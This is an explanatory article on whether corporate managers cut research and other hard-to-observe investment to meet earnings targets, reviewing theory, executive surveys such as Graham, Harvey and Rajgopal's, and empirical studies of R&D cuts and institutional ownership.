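# Do managers cut research and other hidden investment to meet earnings targets? The empirical evidence

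## How earnings targets can make research spending a tempting cut

Managerial myopia means giving up a firm's long-run value to raise its current earnings or share price. Economists have looked for it mostly in research spending. A company pays for research now and earns from it years later, if at all, so cutting the research budget raises this year's profit, and any damage appears after the year's results are out. The same is true of maintenance, staff training, advertising, workplace safety, and safety research at AI companies. Outsiders often cannot see how much a firm spends on these things, or can see the amount but not what it buys. Economists suspect that managers cut such spending when profit is about to fall slightly short of a figure that other people are watching.

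### The figures that other people watch

Companies and investors usually state profit as earnings per share, which is profit after tax divided by the number of shares. A firm with 100 million shares and a profit of $50 million has earned $0.50 a share. US public companies have reported quarterly since 1970, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SEC Proposes to Implement Optional Semiannual Reporting* (2026), so they face an earnings target four times a year. In May 2026 the US markets regulator, the SEC, proposed a rule that would let companies file half-yearly reports instead (*Semiannual Reporting*, 2026).

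Degeorge, Patel and Zeckhauser (1999), in *Earnings Management to Exceed Thresholds*, identified three earnings targets. Executives want to report a profit, to earn at least as much as in the same period a year before, and to match the consensus of analysts' forecasts. The consensus is the mean or median of the forecasts of a company's earnings made by analysts, who work mostly for brokers and banks. Degeorge and colleagues used the mean of forecasts available late in the quarter, whereas Terry (2023), in *The Macro Impact of Short-Termism*, used the median at the start of the fiscal year. The timing matters because anecdotal evidence suggests that executives persuade analysts to lower their forecasts as the announcement approaches, and a company can meet a lowered forecast without cutting anything.

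A firm that earns $0.49 a share is worth about as much as one that earns $0.50, but Degeorge and colleagues argue that the penny can matter because the people who judge firms often have to make yes-or-no decisions. A bank may lend only to companies that report a profit, because adjusting the interest rate to each borrower's results is harder. A board must either keep its chief executive or dismiss him. Six straight years of rising earnings are also easier to describe to shareholders than five years of growth and one 1% dip. The threshold can matter even if few boards care about it. In one of their examples, only a quarter of boards do, but those boards have a 40% chance of dismissing an executive who misses it. An executive who doesn't know which kind of board he has therefore faces a 10% risk of losing his job if he misses the threshold, which may be enough to influence his decisions.

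Their model gives the executive a bonus for reaching the target and lets him borrow profit from next year, but each extra dollar of earnings this year lowers next year's by more than a dollar. Borrowing is worthwhile if he is slightly below the target, but if he is far below it, borrowing enough to reach it would cost more than the bonus is worth. He then does better to push income into next year, where it can help him reach the next target. If he is above the target, he has some reason to hold profit back. The temptation to borrow is therefore strongest at firms that would otherwise just miss the target, so unusually few firms should report profits just below it and unusually many just above it, a pattern economists call bunching.

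### Why cutting research works faster than cancelling a machine

An accounting rule makes research a convenient cut for managers who need more profit to meet a target. US companies must expense most research and development (R&D), which means subtracting the whole cost from profit in the period when they incur it. They capitalise most equipment instead, recording it as an asset on the balance sheet and subtracting its cost gradually, as depreciation, over the years they expect to use it. The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which writes the US rules, adopted this treatment of research in 1974. The FASB's *Recognition of Intangibles* (2024) explains that the future benefits of research are "at best uncertain" when a company spends the money. A company can resell a lathe or use it for other work, but it can't do either with a failed experiment.

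Some research and development spending does count as an asset. Under the 1974 standard (extracts at Western Kentucky University), firms capitalise laboratory equipment that has other possible uses, but immediately expense equipment that is good for only one research project. Companies that sell software capitalise their development costs once they have established that the product is technically feasible. Under international rules, firms also expense research, but they must capitalise development spending that meets conditions including technical feasibility and a probable economic benefit. There is little pressure to change US practice. Investors told the FASB that they would keep the present treatment and would like more detailed disclosure, according to its *Accounting for and Disclosure of Intangibles* (2025). The board discussed research accounting again in May 2026 and left the rule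 unchanged, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Tech Innovation Accounting Project Tabled for Now by US Board* (2026).

Suppose a company has 100 million shares, analysts' consensus forecast is earnings of $0.50 a share, and in the autumn the finance director sees that earnings for the year will be $0.48. The shortfall is $0.02 a share, or $2 million of after-tax profit. With tax at 21%, each dollar cut from expenses adds $0.79 to after-tax profit, so the company needs to cut about $2.5 million ($2 million ÷ 0.79) to meet the forecast. Postponing some contract research, leaving a few posts empty and buying fewer laboratory supplies would save that much.

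Cancelling a $2.5 million machine instead would raise this year's earnings much less. The company would have spread the machine's cost evenly over ten years, so cancelling it adds only $0.25 million to a full year's pre-tax profit. That is about $0.2 million after tax, or a fifth of a cent per share, when the company needs two cents. Even this assumes the machine would have been ready in January. Depreciation begins when an asset is ready for use, as PwC's guide to the rules explains, so cancelling a machine due in October avoids only three months of depreciation, or about $60,000 before tax. To close the whole gap this way, the company would have had to cancel about $25 million of machinery at the start of the year. Cancelling the machine keeps as much cash in the bank as cutting $2.5 million of research, but only the research cut raises this year's earnings enough to meet the target.

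Research budgets are also large enough for a cut to cover an earnings shortfall. R&D equals around 60% of profits for a typical firm in Terry's data. In 2008, US companies spent about 40% of their internal R&D budgets on materials, specialised equipment and facilities, and a firm can trim its supplies and facilities costs quickly without dismissing any researchers.

### Changing the business or changing the books

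A finance director can also raise profit by $2.5 million without cutting research. Accountants distinguish real earnings management, in which managers change what the business does in order to report a desired profit, from accrual earnings management, in which they change only accounting estimates. (Accruals are entries that assign revenues and costs to periods other than the ones in which cash changes hands.) Degeorge and colleagues make nearly the same distinction, using the terms "direct" management and "misreporting". Real earnings management includes delaying maintenance or training, and cutting prices in December to bring sales into the current year. For an accrual version, suppose the company in the example had set aside $12 million for customers who will not pay their bills. If the finance director now decides that $9.5 million is enough, pre-tax profit rises by $2.5 million and the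 company's research is unaffected.

Accrual management doesn't stop any work, so it may seem less harmful than cutting research. But an auditor has to accept the new estimate, whereas a company can cancel an experiment without an auditor's approval. And if the customers do default, the company records the loss in a later year, which makes that year's target harder to reach.

A manager under heavy pressure may leave research alone because lowering the bad-debt estimate is enough to meet the target. A study that looks only at research spending will miss that response. In Terry's model, managers who expect profit to land close to the target both trim research and use accounting choices to raise reported profit.

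### Why sceptical investors do not remove the incentive

Stein (1989), in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, argued that managers will give up good investments to inflate earnings even when investors see through it. Investors use current earnings to forecast future ones, so higher earnings today raise the share price, and a manager who cares about that price gains by inflating earnings at the firm's later expense. Investors know this, so they mark down reported earnings by the amount of inflation they expect. They would mark down an honest manager's earnings too, making his firm look weaker than it is. He therefore inflates earnings as investors expect, which fools nobody but still loses the firm good projects. Stein likens this to the prisoner's dilemma, where both sides would do better by cooperating but neither can rely on the other to do so. In his model the manager turns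 down every project that returns less than a hurdle rate h, where 1 + h = [(1 + r) / (1 − π)] × [1 + πα/r]. Here r is the return that shareholders require, π is the fraction of his shares that the manager will sell at the current price, and α is the weight that investors put on current earnings when they forecast later ones. If π is zero, h equals r, and he accepts every project that returns at least what shareholders require. With r at 10%, α at 0.3 and π at only 2%, the hurdle rate is about 19%.

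The argument depends on investment being hidden from outsiders. If investors could see a manager cancel a good project, they could allow for it when they valued the firm. Stein's examples are extra attention to clients, which looks like an ordinary operating cost, and low prices meant to win market share, which look like thin margins. Research is only partly hidden. US companies must disclose their total R&D expense, so investors can see when it falls, but it is much harder to tell whether the company dropped a promising project or a hopeless one.

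Stein concluded that managers are least likely to sacrifice the investments that show up most clearly in company accounts, such as plant and equipment. This makes the theory harder to test. Researchers study R&D partly because companies publish the figure, but cuts to spending that companies don't itemise could be larger, and ordinary accounting data would not reveal them.

### Telling a target-driven cut from an ordinary one

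Even if the company in the example cuts research by $2.5 million and reports $0.50 a share, the cut may not be myopic. A failed drug trial, for example, could reduce both the firm's expected profit and the amount of research worth doing. Weak demand can lower both this year's earnings and the likely return on new products. Poor prospects would therefore produce the same association between disappointing profits and research cuts as pressure from a target, so the fact that struggling firms spend less on research is weak evidence that targets cause the cuts. Even a cut that a manager makes purely to meet the target may not harm shareholders. Terry models managers who enjoy the prestige of a large research programme and would overspend on it without a target.

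Researchers have tried to separate the effect of pressure to meet targets from the effect of a firm's prospects in roughly three ways. One is to compare firms on either side of a threshold. If analysts forecast $0.50 for two companies, and one earned $0.50 and the other $0.49, the two should have fairly similar prospects. If research consistently grows more slowly at the firms that just met the forecast, the target is a plausible reason. But managers have some control over which side their firm lands on, and the research cut may be what carried it across. Firms with stronger businesses can also cut research with less harm, so more of them may end up just meeting the forecast. Terry makes this comparison and says it is not causal evidence. He uses a jump in research growth at the threshold to detect manipulation, not to measure what meeting a target does to a firm.

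Another approach compares changes over time. Suppose a new rule raises earnings pressure at some firms but not others. Research growth falls from 8% to 4% at the pressured firms and from 8% to 7% at the others. The one-point fall at the unaffected firms is used to estimate what would have happened at the pressured firms without the rule, so the estimated effect of the pressure is the remaining three percentage points. Lasting differences between the groups, such as the pressured firms always having spent more on research, do not bias this estimate. The method assumes that research growth would have changed by the same amount in both groups without the rule. Nobody can observe that directly, but it is more plausible if the groups moved together in the years before.

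The third way is to find an outside event that changes only the pressure on managers. For example, an executive's contract may have set, years earlier, the month when he can first sell a block of shares. When that month arrives, he has more reason to care about the current share price, but the date has no obvious connection with how the firm's projects are going. If research growth drops around such dates, poor prospects are an unlikely explanation. Critics of these studies usually doubt that the event changes only the pressure. It may also bring new owners, new information or new costs, any of which could change research spending even if earnings targets played no part. And even a sound estimate from executives who are about to sell shares may be a poor guide to those who are not.

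## What financial executives said they would do to hit a target

Company accounts can show that a research budget fell but not why, so some researchers have asked finance chiefs, who usually know. The best-known survey is by Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005), in *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*. In the autumn of 2003 they emailed a questionnaire to 3,174 members of an organisation of financial executives, and they left paper copies on the chairs at a conference in New York. About one person in ten replied, giving them answers from 401 firms. They could identify 312 of these as public companies, and most of their percentages cover only those. They also interviewed 20 executives for 40 to 90 minutes each. A companion paper, Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2006), *Value Destruction and Financial Reporting Decisions*, brings the number of interviews to 22.

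The timing may have affected the answers. Enron, an energy company, had collapsed in an accounting scandal two years earlier, and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 had since made executives certify their companies' accounts. Graham and colleagues told respondents to ignore fraud and consider only what the accounting rules allow.

### Three percentages that are easy to mix up

Graham and colleagues asked executives to imagine that the quarter was nearly over and their company looked likely to miss its earnings target. They listed nine lawful steps and asked which the company might take. The most popular was to cut discretionary spending, meaning spending that managers can reduce quickly without losing current sales. Some 79.9% of respondents agreed that their company might do this, and 11.2% disagreed. A smaller majority, 55.3%, agreed that it might delay a new project "even if this entails a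 small sacrifice in value", and 23.5% disagreed.

Fewer executives said they might use accounting methods. About 40% might book revenue a quarter early where the rules allowed either quarter, and 28% might draw down reserves they had set aside earlier. Only 7.9% might change an accounting assumption, such as the bad-debt estimate that the finance director lowered in the previous example.

The 79.9% is not the share of executives who would cut research, because the question gave research, advertising and maintenance as examples of discretionary spending. The question also didn't mention lost value, so an executive who would cancel a mediocre advertising campaign could agree as readily as one who would stop a promising drug trial. The 55.3% is stronger evidence that executives would sacrifice value to hit a target, because those executives accepted that the delay would cost shareholders something,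 though the question specified a small cost and a delay rather than a cancellation.

The survey's most famous number, 78%, comes from a different question, about how much value the firm would give up to avoid a "bumpy earnings path". Of the respondents, 22% said none, 52% a small amount, 24% a moderate amount and 2% a large amount, so the 78% includes everyone who would give up any value. Two-thirds of that group would give up only a small amount, and the questionnaire didn't define "small".

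Smoothing earnings is different from hitting a target, and it needn't involve cutting investment. One company in the interviews made an unexpected gain of $400 million when it sold a business. It didn't want to report the whole gain at once, so it bought financial contracts that let it report $40 million in each of the next ten quarters. Shareholders paid for the contracts, but the company wasn't short of a target and didn't cut research. Smoothing can even raise research spending. The finance chief of a research-intensive firm said the firm spent the surplus on research when earnings were heading above the range it had told investors to expect. When earnings were heading below that range, a "disinvestment trigger" led the firm to postpone or drop profitable research projects.

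It is therefore a mistake to cite the 78% as the share of executives who would reject a profitable project to hit a target. The confusion goes back at least to a press release from Duke's Fuqua School of Business, *Three of Four Financial Executives Willing to Sacrifice Shareholder Value*. Its headline ends with the words "to Meet Earnings Expectations", but its first sentence is correctly about earnings that rise smoothly from year to year. In defence of the headline, Graham and colleagues found that finance chiefs tend to conflate the two ideas, since missed forecasts and uneven earnings both make investors nervous. But they did ask about giving up value to hit a target, in the question on delaying a project, and 55.3% said they would delay it.

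### A profitable project that would miss the forecast

Graham and colleagues also gave the executives a hypothetical case. A company's cost of capital, the return its investors require, is 12%. Near the end of the quarter, it finds a project that would return 16% with the same risk as the rest of the business. Investing $100 in the project for a year would return $116, which is $4 more than investors require, so the project is worth doing. Starting it would lower this quarter's earnings by ten cents a share, and the analysts' consensus forecast is $1.90 a share. For each of four earnings levels, executives gave the probability that their company would go ahead, in steps of 20 percentage points.

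| Earnings per share without the project | Earnings per share with it | Average stated probability of going ahead | Executives answering 100% | Executives answering 0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | $1.90 | 80% | 45% | 4% |
| $1.90 | $1.80 | 59% | 18% | 10% |
| $1.80 | $1.70 | 55% | 17% | 14% |
| $1.40 | $1.30 | 52% | 19% | 20% |

The project and its ten-cent cost are the same in every row. The second row differs from the first only in that the ten cents take the company below the forecast, and the average probability drops by 21 points. This is the survey's clearest evidence that the target itself matters, because the question holds the project's quality fixed, which is very hard to do with real companies.

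In the second case, executives put the probability of taking the project at 59% on average. Graham and colleagues describe this, not quite accurately, as only 59% of respondents being willing to take it. Two-thirds of executives put the chance of going ahead at 60% or more even when it meant missing the forecast, and only one in ten ruled the project out. Most of the change between the two cases came from executives who had been certain and became less so.

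In the first case, where the company would still meet the forecast, the average was only 80%. Some executives may have wanted to beat the forecast, or to keep a few cents' margin in case of late bad news. Others may work for firms that require a return above 16% on every project. A higher required return would lower the answers in all four rows, but it can't explain why they fall from one row to the next.

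The average probability of going ahead with the project was lowest in the last row, where the company was heading for $1.40, and only 12% of executives were more willing to go ahead at $1.40 than at $1.80. This puzzled the researchers, who had expected more executives to go ahead at $1.40 because the company would miss the $1.90 forecast either way. Degeorge and colleagues' model also suggests this, since a manager far below the target has nothing to gain from raising earnings by another ten cents.

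One possible explanation is that executives think investors punish a 60-cent miss more than a 50-cent one. A few of those interviewed said that the share price falls hard after a miss but barely responds to how far a company beats the forecast, which would make ten cents matter more below the target than above it. Another is that a firm 50 cents short is probably in trouble, and its managers hesitate to start anything new. The answers suggest that firms hold back even when they are more than a cent or two from the forecast. If firms far below a target also hold back because of it, studies that compare their actual spending with that of firms close to the target will understate the effect of the pressure.

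Executives at technology firms (software and biotechnology) were more willing to give up the project. In the second case their average probability of taking it was 51%, against 61% at other firms, and in the third it was 45% against 58%. They were also more likely to say they might cut discretionary spending (90% against 79%) or delay a project (72% against 53%). These firms have the most research to cut, but the sample included only about 40 of them, and the gap in the second case is only marginally significant.

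Many companies give earnings guidance, telling analysts roughly what earnings to expect. Firms that did this a lot gave an average answer of 56% in the second case, compared with 64% at firms that gave little or no guidance. Missing a number that management supplied is especially awkward, because it suggests that managers can't predict their own business. But firms that give more guidance also tend to be larger and have more analysts following them, so the guidance may not be what lowers their answers.

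### Why a small miss worries executives

When Graham and colleagues asked why companies try to meet earnings targets, 86.3% of executives agreed that it builds credibility with investors and 82.2% that it maintains or raises the share price. The outside reputation of the management team came next, at 77.4%. Only 40.1% agreed that meeting targets helps employees earn bonuses, and 30.3% disagreed. About a quarter cited the risk of breaching the terms of the company's loans.

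In interviews, executives talked about their careers more than their pay. They thought other employers would see repeated misses as a sign of incompetence or poor forecasting. "I miss the target, I'm out of a job," one said. They also said bonuses might not matter much because companies often set an internal earnings target above the analysts' consensus. Bonuses depend on the internal target, so a manager who just reaches the consensus may still get no bonus.

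The low ranking of bonuses in 2003 is weak evidence that pay doesn't affect these decisions. Graham and colleagues concede that an executive may find it easier to admit to worrying about the share price than about a bonus. For *Earnings Quality*, Dichev, Graham and colleagues (2013) later asked 169 finance chiefs of public companies why companies *in general* use accounting discretion to misrepresent their performance. Executive pay was a reason according to 88.6% of them, close to the 93.5% who chose the share price. Executives may be franker about other people's motives than about their own. The later question also covered pay of every kind, not just bonuses, and one finance chief told the researchers that companies had increasingly made share awards depend on earnings.

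Executives thought investors would read a great deal into a miss of even a penny a share. Four-fifths said a miss creates uncertainty about the firm's prospects, and 60% said outsiders might suspect previously unknown problems. Several finance chiefs assumed that every company manages its earnings, so any healthy company should be able to find an extra cent or two, and one that can't must have used up its reserves. One compared a missed target to a cockroach, because people who see one assume there are many more.

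This closely resembles the trap in Stein's model, where investors expect every manager to inflate earnings and so undervalue one who doesn't. For the companion paper, Graham and colleagues asked finance chiefs whether a company could escape it. In their hypothetical, a company that missed the forecast by a few cents told analysts that it had known of ten lawful ways to close the gap, five in its accounts and five in its operations, and had chosen to use none. No finance chief found this credible, and some worried that it would sound arrogant.

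### How far to believe the answers

These percentages describe what executives said their companies might do. Graham and colleagues acknowledge that beliefs and actions can differ, and that executives may repeat explanations they learned at business school. The questions were about quarterly targets, and evidence published in 2025 on actual spending around those targets does not fit the answers well.

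The interviews come closer to actual behaviour, because several executives described sacrifices their companies had already made. Eighteen of the 20 said they faced a trade-off between delivering earnings now and making the best long-run decisions. One company had put off maintenance even though this meant replacing the equipment sooner. Another patched up a plant for several years when a full refurbishment would have been the better investment, because refurbishing would have reduced earnings all at once. In the companion paper, Graham and colleagues describe a prominent firm that had four very valuable long-term projects and enough capital for all of them. It took on only two because the finance chief worried about missing the next few quarters' targets. These cases show that such cuts happen, but they provide little evidence of how often, because the researchers chose the firms for variety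 rather than at random.

The low response rate is a more serious problem. Nine out of ten people who could have answered didn't, and those who did may have had stronger feelings about earnings pressure. Graham and colleagues checked for this and found that executives who replied early gave much the same answers as those who replied late, and that the 129 who named their company answered like those who stayed anonymous. This is mildly reassuring, but neither check can establish how the people who never replied would have answered. The sample also leans towards large, profitable companies, so it is a poor guide to start-ups or firms in distress.

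Graham and colleagues suggest that their results may be a lower bound, because people don't like admitting to decisions that destroy value. This is less plausible for the many executives who didn't see the decisions as shameful. Fifteen of the 20 interviewed thought that every company would or should take such steps, provided that they were lawful and the sacrifice wasn't too large. Many preferred a small loss of long-run value to the turmoil that follows a missed target. One also complained of having to put the company's disclosures "in the hands of children", meaning young analysts. In a press release from Duke's Fuqua School of Business, Harvey speculates that executives were so frank because they wanted to draw attention to the market's obsession with short-term earnings. If he is right, some of them had a reason to exaggerate, and the percentages could be too high.

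The private companies' answers are another reason not to attribute the whole 79.9% to the stock market. Of the 46 private companies in Graham and colleagues' sample, 86% said they might cut discretionary spending to reach an earnings target, slightly more than the public companies, even though private companies have no share price to protect. The researchers suggest that these companies worry about their lenders instead, and want a steady record in case they later sell shares to the public. The survey supports this, since 70% of the private companies cited loan terms as a reason to meet targets. But a company can also cut its budget in a bad quarter because money is tight, and answers to a question about discretionary spending would include those cuts too.

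Executives may have preferred cutting spending to adjusting the accounts partly because the survey came after Enron, when they feared that a regulator might treat even a proper accounting choice as manipulation. One finance chief mentioned that auditors can't easily challenge ordinary business decisions. Executives may also have been more willing to admit to cutting spending than to adjusting the accounts. But Graham and colleagues cite a survey from 1990, before Enron, in which Bruns and Merchant found that managers already considered it more ethical to manage earnings through operating decisions than through accounting.

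In the companion paper, Graham and colleagues assert that companies trying to hit earnings targets destroy more value than the high-profile frauds did. The survey can't support this, because executives chose between a "small", "moderate" and "large" sacrifice and were not asked for an amount.

### What other surveys found

An earlier survey of chief executives gave a very different impression. For *A CEO Survey of U.S. Companies' Time Horizons and Hurdle Rates*, Poterba and Summers (1995) wrote to the heads of the 1,000 largest US companies in autumn 1990 and received 228 usable replies. They asked whether the company had ever decided against a profitable investment because the stock market might penalise it. Of those who answered, 81% said never and fewer than 1% said frequently.

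The same chief executives also said that they would increase long-term investment by an average of 20.7% if the stock market valued it properly, though 45% would have raised it by less than a tenth and 7% by more than half. Poterba and Summers point out that such an increase is inconsistent with never turning down a good project for fear of the market, and they advise caution. Perhaps fear of the market shapes the overall budget, so that many projects never reach the chief executive for him to reject. Or the 20.7% may mostly express a belief that investors undervalue the company. Nearly three-quarters of respondents held that belief, and one told the researchers that any chief executive who called his own company overvalued should be fired.

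The gap between the 81% in 1990 and the 55.3% in 2003 has several possible causes. Poterba and Summers asked what the company had done, whereas Graham and colleagues asked what it might do. That difference is probably important, and it is a reason not to treat the 2003 percentages as estimates of how many companies really cut. Rejecting a project is more drastic than delaying one, and chief executives may see fewer end-of-quarter adjustments than their finance chiefs do. The pressure may also have grown between the two surveys. One finance chief told Graham and colleagues that the "near-obsession with earnings" had begun in the late 1980s and peaked during the internet boom.

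Dichev and colleagues, including all three researchers from the 2003 survey, tried to estimate how common earnings management is. In late 2011 they emailed a survey to about 10,300 addresses, and only 5.4% responded. The finance chiefs of public companies guessed, on average, that 18.4% of companies use accounting discretion in any given year to report earnings that misrepresent their performance. They put the typical misstatement at about 10% of earnings. On average, they thought around 59% of these companies were overstating earnings and the rest were understating them, often to save profit for later.

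The 18.4% and the 79.9% measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't show that the earlier survey exaggerated. Dichev and colleagues asked about reporting choices, so a company that cancelled experiments and then reported its profit accurately wouldn't count. Their figure is also for a single year, whereas the 79.9% includes companies that might cut spending to avoid missing a target but seldom come close to missing one. Their respondents were also guessing about other companies. The guesses varied widely, and finance chiefs of private firms put the share much higher, at 30.4%.

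More recent surveys address the question less directly. In a survey that McKinsey (2014) commissioned jointly with a Canadian pension fund manager, 79% of executives and directors felt the most pressure to deliver financial results within two years or less, but this does not show how they responded to that pressure. A 2023 survey of 1,000 finance leaders by the accounting firm EY is more direct. According to CFO Dive, 76% said that economic conditions were putting pressure on them to hit short-term earnings targets, and 50% said that they were meeting those targets by reducing funding for areas they considered long-term priorities. About a third planned cuts to technology within the next year, and a similar share planned cuts to talent and culture.

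EY's respondents described current decisions, which is an advantage over the hypothetical questions of 2003. But they answered during an economic squeeze, when companies have other reasons to cut, and a "long-term priority" can be anything from new software to environmental programmes. The problem of other reasons to cut is more obvious in a poll by Gartner (2025), a research and advisory firm. Nearly half of the senior executives it polled planned to reduce budgets and spending in the second quarter, but the question was about their response to changes in US federal policy, not about earnings targets.

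## Research cuts to reverse a small earnings decline, and the role of high-turnover investors

Researchers can use published accounts to check whether companies behave as the finance chiefs described. In *The Effect of Concern about Reported Income on Discretionary Spending Decisions*, Baber, Fairfield and Haggard (1991) found that US companies spent less on research when their usual budget would have caused a loss or a fall in profit.

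Testing whether managers cut research to avoid an earnings decline is difficult because reported profit already includes the effect of any cut. A company that cuts research to avoid a decline can report the same profit as one that avoided it without a cut. García Osma and Young's *R&D Expenditure and Earnings Targets* explains the usual solution, which is to add research spending back to profit and compare that figure with the target.

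Suppose a company earned $30 million before research last year and spent $10 million on research, so it reported earnings of $20 million (ignoring tax). Its managers want to report at least $20 million again this year. Whether cutting research can help depends on this year's earnings before research.

| Profit before research this year | Reported profit if research stays at $10 million | Cut needed to report $20 million |
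|---|---|---|
| $31 million | $21 million | None |
| $27 million | $17 million | $3 million |
| $15 million | $5 million | $15 million, more than the whole research budget |

Managers who care about the target have a reason to cut research at earnings of $27 million but not at $31 million. At $15 million, they might still cut research to make the decline look smaller, or they might decide that they can't reach the target and not cut it.

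García Osma and Young ran this test on 3,410 sets of annual accounts from UK companies between the end of 1989 and the end of 2002, using zero and the previous year's profit as targets. Companies cut research more often when profit before research fell short of the target than when it exceeded it. They also cut research more often in the year after missing a target. Research fell in 46% of the years after a loss, compared with 33% of the years after a profit. Both patterns held when García Osma and Young allowed for how well the business was doing.

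Earnings pressure in the current year had less effect at companies that spent heavily on research, perhaps because they depended on it to compete. The survey by Graham and colleagues suggests the opposite, since executives at technology firms were the most likely to say they might make cuts.

When the target is last year's profit, a company in the $27 million position must have earned less before research spending than it did a year ago, and one in the $31 million position must have earned more. The comparison therefore can't fully separate the effect of pressure to meet the target from the effect of weaker prospects.

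### Who owns the companies that cut

In *The Influence of Institutional Investors on Myopic R&D Investment Behavior*, Bushee (1998) studied only US companies from 1983 to 1994 whose profit before research had fallen from the previous year by an amount that a research cut could reverse. They all had a small decline and the means to hide it, so the decline alone can't explain why some cut research and others didn't.

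He then estimated how the probability of a cut varied with who owned the shares. His model allowed for other influences on research budgets, including the previous year's change in the company's own research, the change across its industry and its growth prospects. He counted any annual fall in research spending as a cut, even if it fell only because a large project had finished on schedule. This makes the measure noisy, but there's no obvious reason for the noise to vary with ownership.

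Bushee studied institutional investors, the mutual funds, pension funds, insurers and banks that invest other people's money. Critics blamed them for short-termism because they trade often and watch quarterly results. Defenders replied that institutions own enough of a company, and know enough about business, to see why its profit has dipped.

Managers were less likely to cut research when institutions as a whole held more of the shares. Bushee (2004), in *Identifying and Attracting the "Right" Investors*, suggests that institutions are more likely than individual investors to recognise that a profit increase achieved by cutting productive research is bad news, so managers have less to gain from it. But managers were more likely to cut research when institutions that trade rapidly and chase momentum (buying shares that have been doing well and selling those that haven't) had "extremely high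 levels of ownership". Bushee found this effect only at those levels, so his study gives little reason to think that a typical mix of institutional owners makes managers short-sighted.

Hansen and Hill (1991), in *Are institutional investors myopic?*, studied 129 companies in four research-intensive industries over ten years and also found signs that those with higher total institutional ownership spent more on research. Wahal and McConnell (2000), in *Do institutional investors exacerbate managerial myopia?*, reached a similar conclusion about research and capital spending, using more than 2,500 US companies from 1988 to 1994. These studies are less informative about earnings targets than Bushee's because they do not isolate companies that could reverse a small earnings decline by cutting research. An institution could be happy with a large research budget in years when the company can afford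 it and still sell at the first sign of a decline.

### Transient, dedicated and quasi-indexing investors

Later researchers have relied heavily on Bushee's classification of institutions. He used the quarterly shareholding reports that US institutions managing more than $100 million must file with the SEC. He measured how long each institution keeps its shares and how large a stake it takes in each company, then used a statistical procedure to sort institutions with similar habits into three groups. Transient institutions trade often and hold small stakes in many companies. Dedicated institutions hold large stakes in a few companies and rarely sell. Quasi-indexers also rarely sell, but they hold small stakes in many companies, much as an index fund does.

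| | Numeric Investors (transient) | Berkshire Hathaway (dedicated) | CalPERS, a California pension fund (quasi-indexer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of portfolio sold each quarter | 73.7% | 0.6% | 8.0% |
| Share of stocks held for at least two years | 25.1% | 75.0% | 98.1% |
| Average stake in each company | 0.4% | 10.9% | 0.8% |
| Number of stocks | 501 | 26 | 1,988 |

Between 1983 and 2002, 31% of institutions were transient, 8% were dedicated and 61% were quasi-indexers. An institution's legal form is a weak predictor of which group it belongs to. Even among pension funds and endowments, which one might expect to be patient, 30% were transient, close to the 37% of investment advisers. Banks were the exception, at 11%.

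Bushee's sorting is fairly crude because it gives each institution one label, even though a large fund company may employ both day-to-day traders and managers who hold shares for a decade. The quarterly reports also miss any shares that an institution buys and sells within the same quarter.

Transient investors can pressure a manager without speaking to him, because they can sell. Bushee (2004) describes work by Ke and Petroni, who used his categories to study companies whose run of rising earnings had ended. Transient institutions had bought heavily during the run, and they often began selling up to a quarter before the company announced the decline. Institutions in his other two categories mostly kept their shares. A manager with many transient owners therefore has reason to expect heavy selling if earnings dip, and cutting research may prevent the dip.

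For this to hurt long-term investment, the share price has to depend too much on near-term profit. Bushee (2001), in *Do Institutional Investors Prefer Near-Term Earnings Over Long-Run Value?*, tested this by dividing each company's value into the assets on its books, the profits expected over about the next four years, and everything after that. Transient institutions preferred companies with more of their value in the near-term profits. Where they held a lot of the shares, the price also depended too much on those profits and too little on later ones. Buying shares that looked underpriced on this measure and selling those that looked overpriced earned significant returns two to three years later, which suggests that the prices had been wrong.

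Bank trust departments also preferred near-term earnings, but Bushee found no significant mispricing in the companies they held. Most banks hold their shares longer, so he concluded that a preference for near-term earnings distorts prices only when the investor also holds shares briefly.

Borochin and Yang (2016), in *The Effects of Institutional Investor Objectives on Firm Valuation and Governance*, also found that companies with more transient owners tended to become overvalued in the next quarter. But when they separated fast trading from thinly spread holdings, the thin spreading of holdings mattered more for prices. Companies whose owners held many small stakes tended to become overvalued whether those owners traded quickly or slowly. An investor with 500 small holdings has little reason to study any of them closely, so inattention may cause some of the damage that people attribute to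 impatience.

### Separating the investors' influence from their choice of companies

Short-term investors may choose companies that were going to cut research anyway. Bushee's 2001 results make this more plausible, because investors who prefer near-term profits will tend to own companies with less to gain from research. Investors who buy during a run of rising earnings will also tend to own companies with a run to protect. In either case, heavy ownership by short-term investors would coincide with research cuts even if those investors had no influence on managers.

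In *Short-Term Investors, Long-Term Investments, and Firm Value*, Cremers, Pareek and Sautner (2019) used the Russell 2000, an index of smaller US companies, to look for a change in ownership that didn't depend on a company's research plans. The index includes companies ranked from about 1,000th to 3,000th by market value at the end of May. A company that climbs from 3,050th to 2,990th therefore joins, even though it is very similar to one that stops at 3,010th. In their 2017 draft, they count about 300 companies a year that join from below.

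Joining the index brings a burst of trading as investors adjust. Transient institutions held an average of 8.5% of these companies before they joined, and 1.9 percentage points more afterwards. Cremers and colleagues compared companies where this share rose a lot with companies where it rose little, before and after they joined. Research spending at the first group fell by 1.3 percentage points relative to the second. This is a noticeable but moderate effect, equal to 11% of the standard deviation (a measure of how widely research spending varies across companies). Earnings before interest and tax, as a percentage of assets, rose by 4.7 points at the first group relative to the second.

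In the year they joined, companies that cut research had a higher market-to-book ratio (the market value of the shares divided by the shareholders' equity recorded in the accounts). The gap was large, at 1.5, and came mostly from companies with a surge of transient owners. The ratio began to fall in the first year after joining and fell faster in later years.

Cremers and colleagues argue that the reversal helps to rule out the possibility that the new investors made managers stop wasting money on research, because the higher valuation should then have lasted. Some investors seem to have mistaken the extra profit for good news and only gradually discovered that it came from research cuts. In Stein's model, no one has to make this mistake. Cremers and colleagues rely on a different model, by Bolton, Scheinkman and Xiong, in which short-term shareholders profit by selling at an inflated price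 to more optimistic buyers. These shareholders give the chief executive short-term pay so that he profits from the inflated price too. Companies with more transient owners did award their chief executives more share options and restricted stock, though this doesn't establish that the investors asked for it.

However, the ranking determines only which companies join the index. Transient investors can still choose among the new members, and they may choose the ones whose earnings are about to rise. The sizes of the two effects add to this concern. In the 2017 draft, Cremers and colleagues measured research as a percentage of assets. If the 1.3 points are on the same scale, the research cut can account for little more than a quarter of the 4.7-point rise in earnings. The rest must have come from something else, perhaps other cuts or a business that was doing better.

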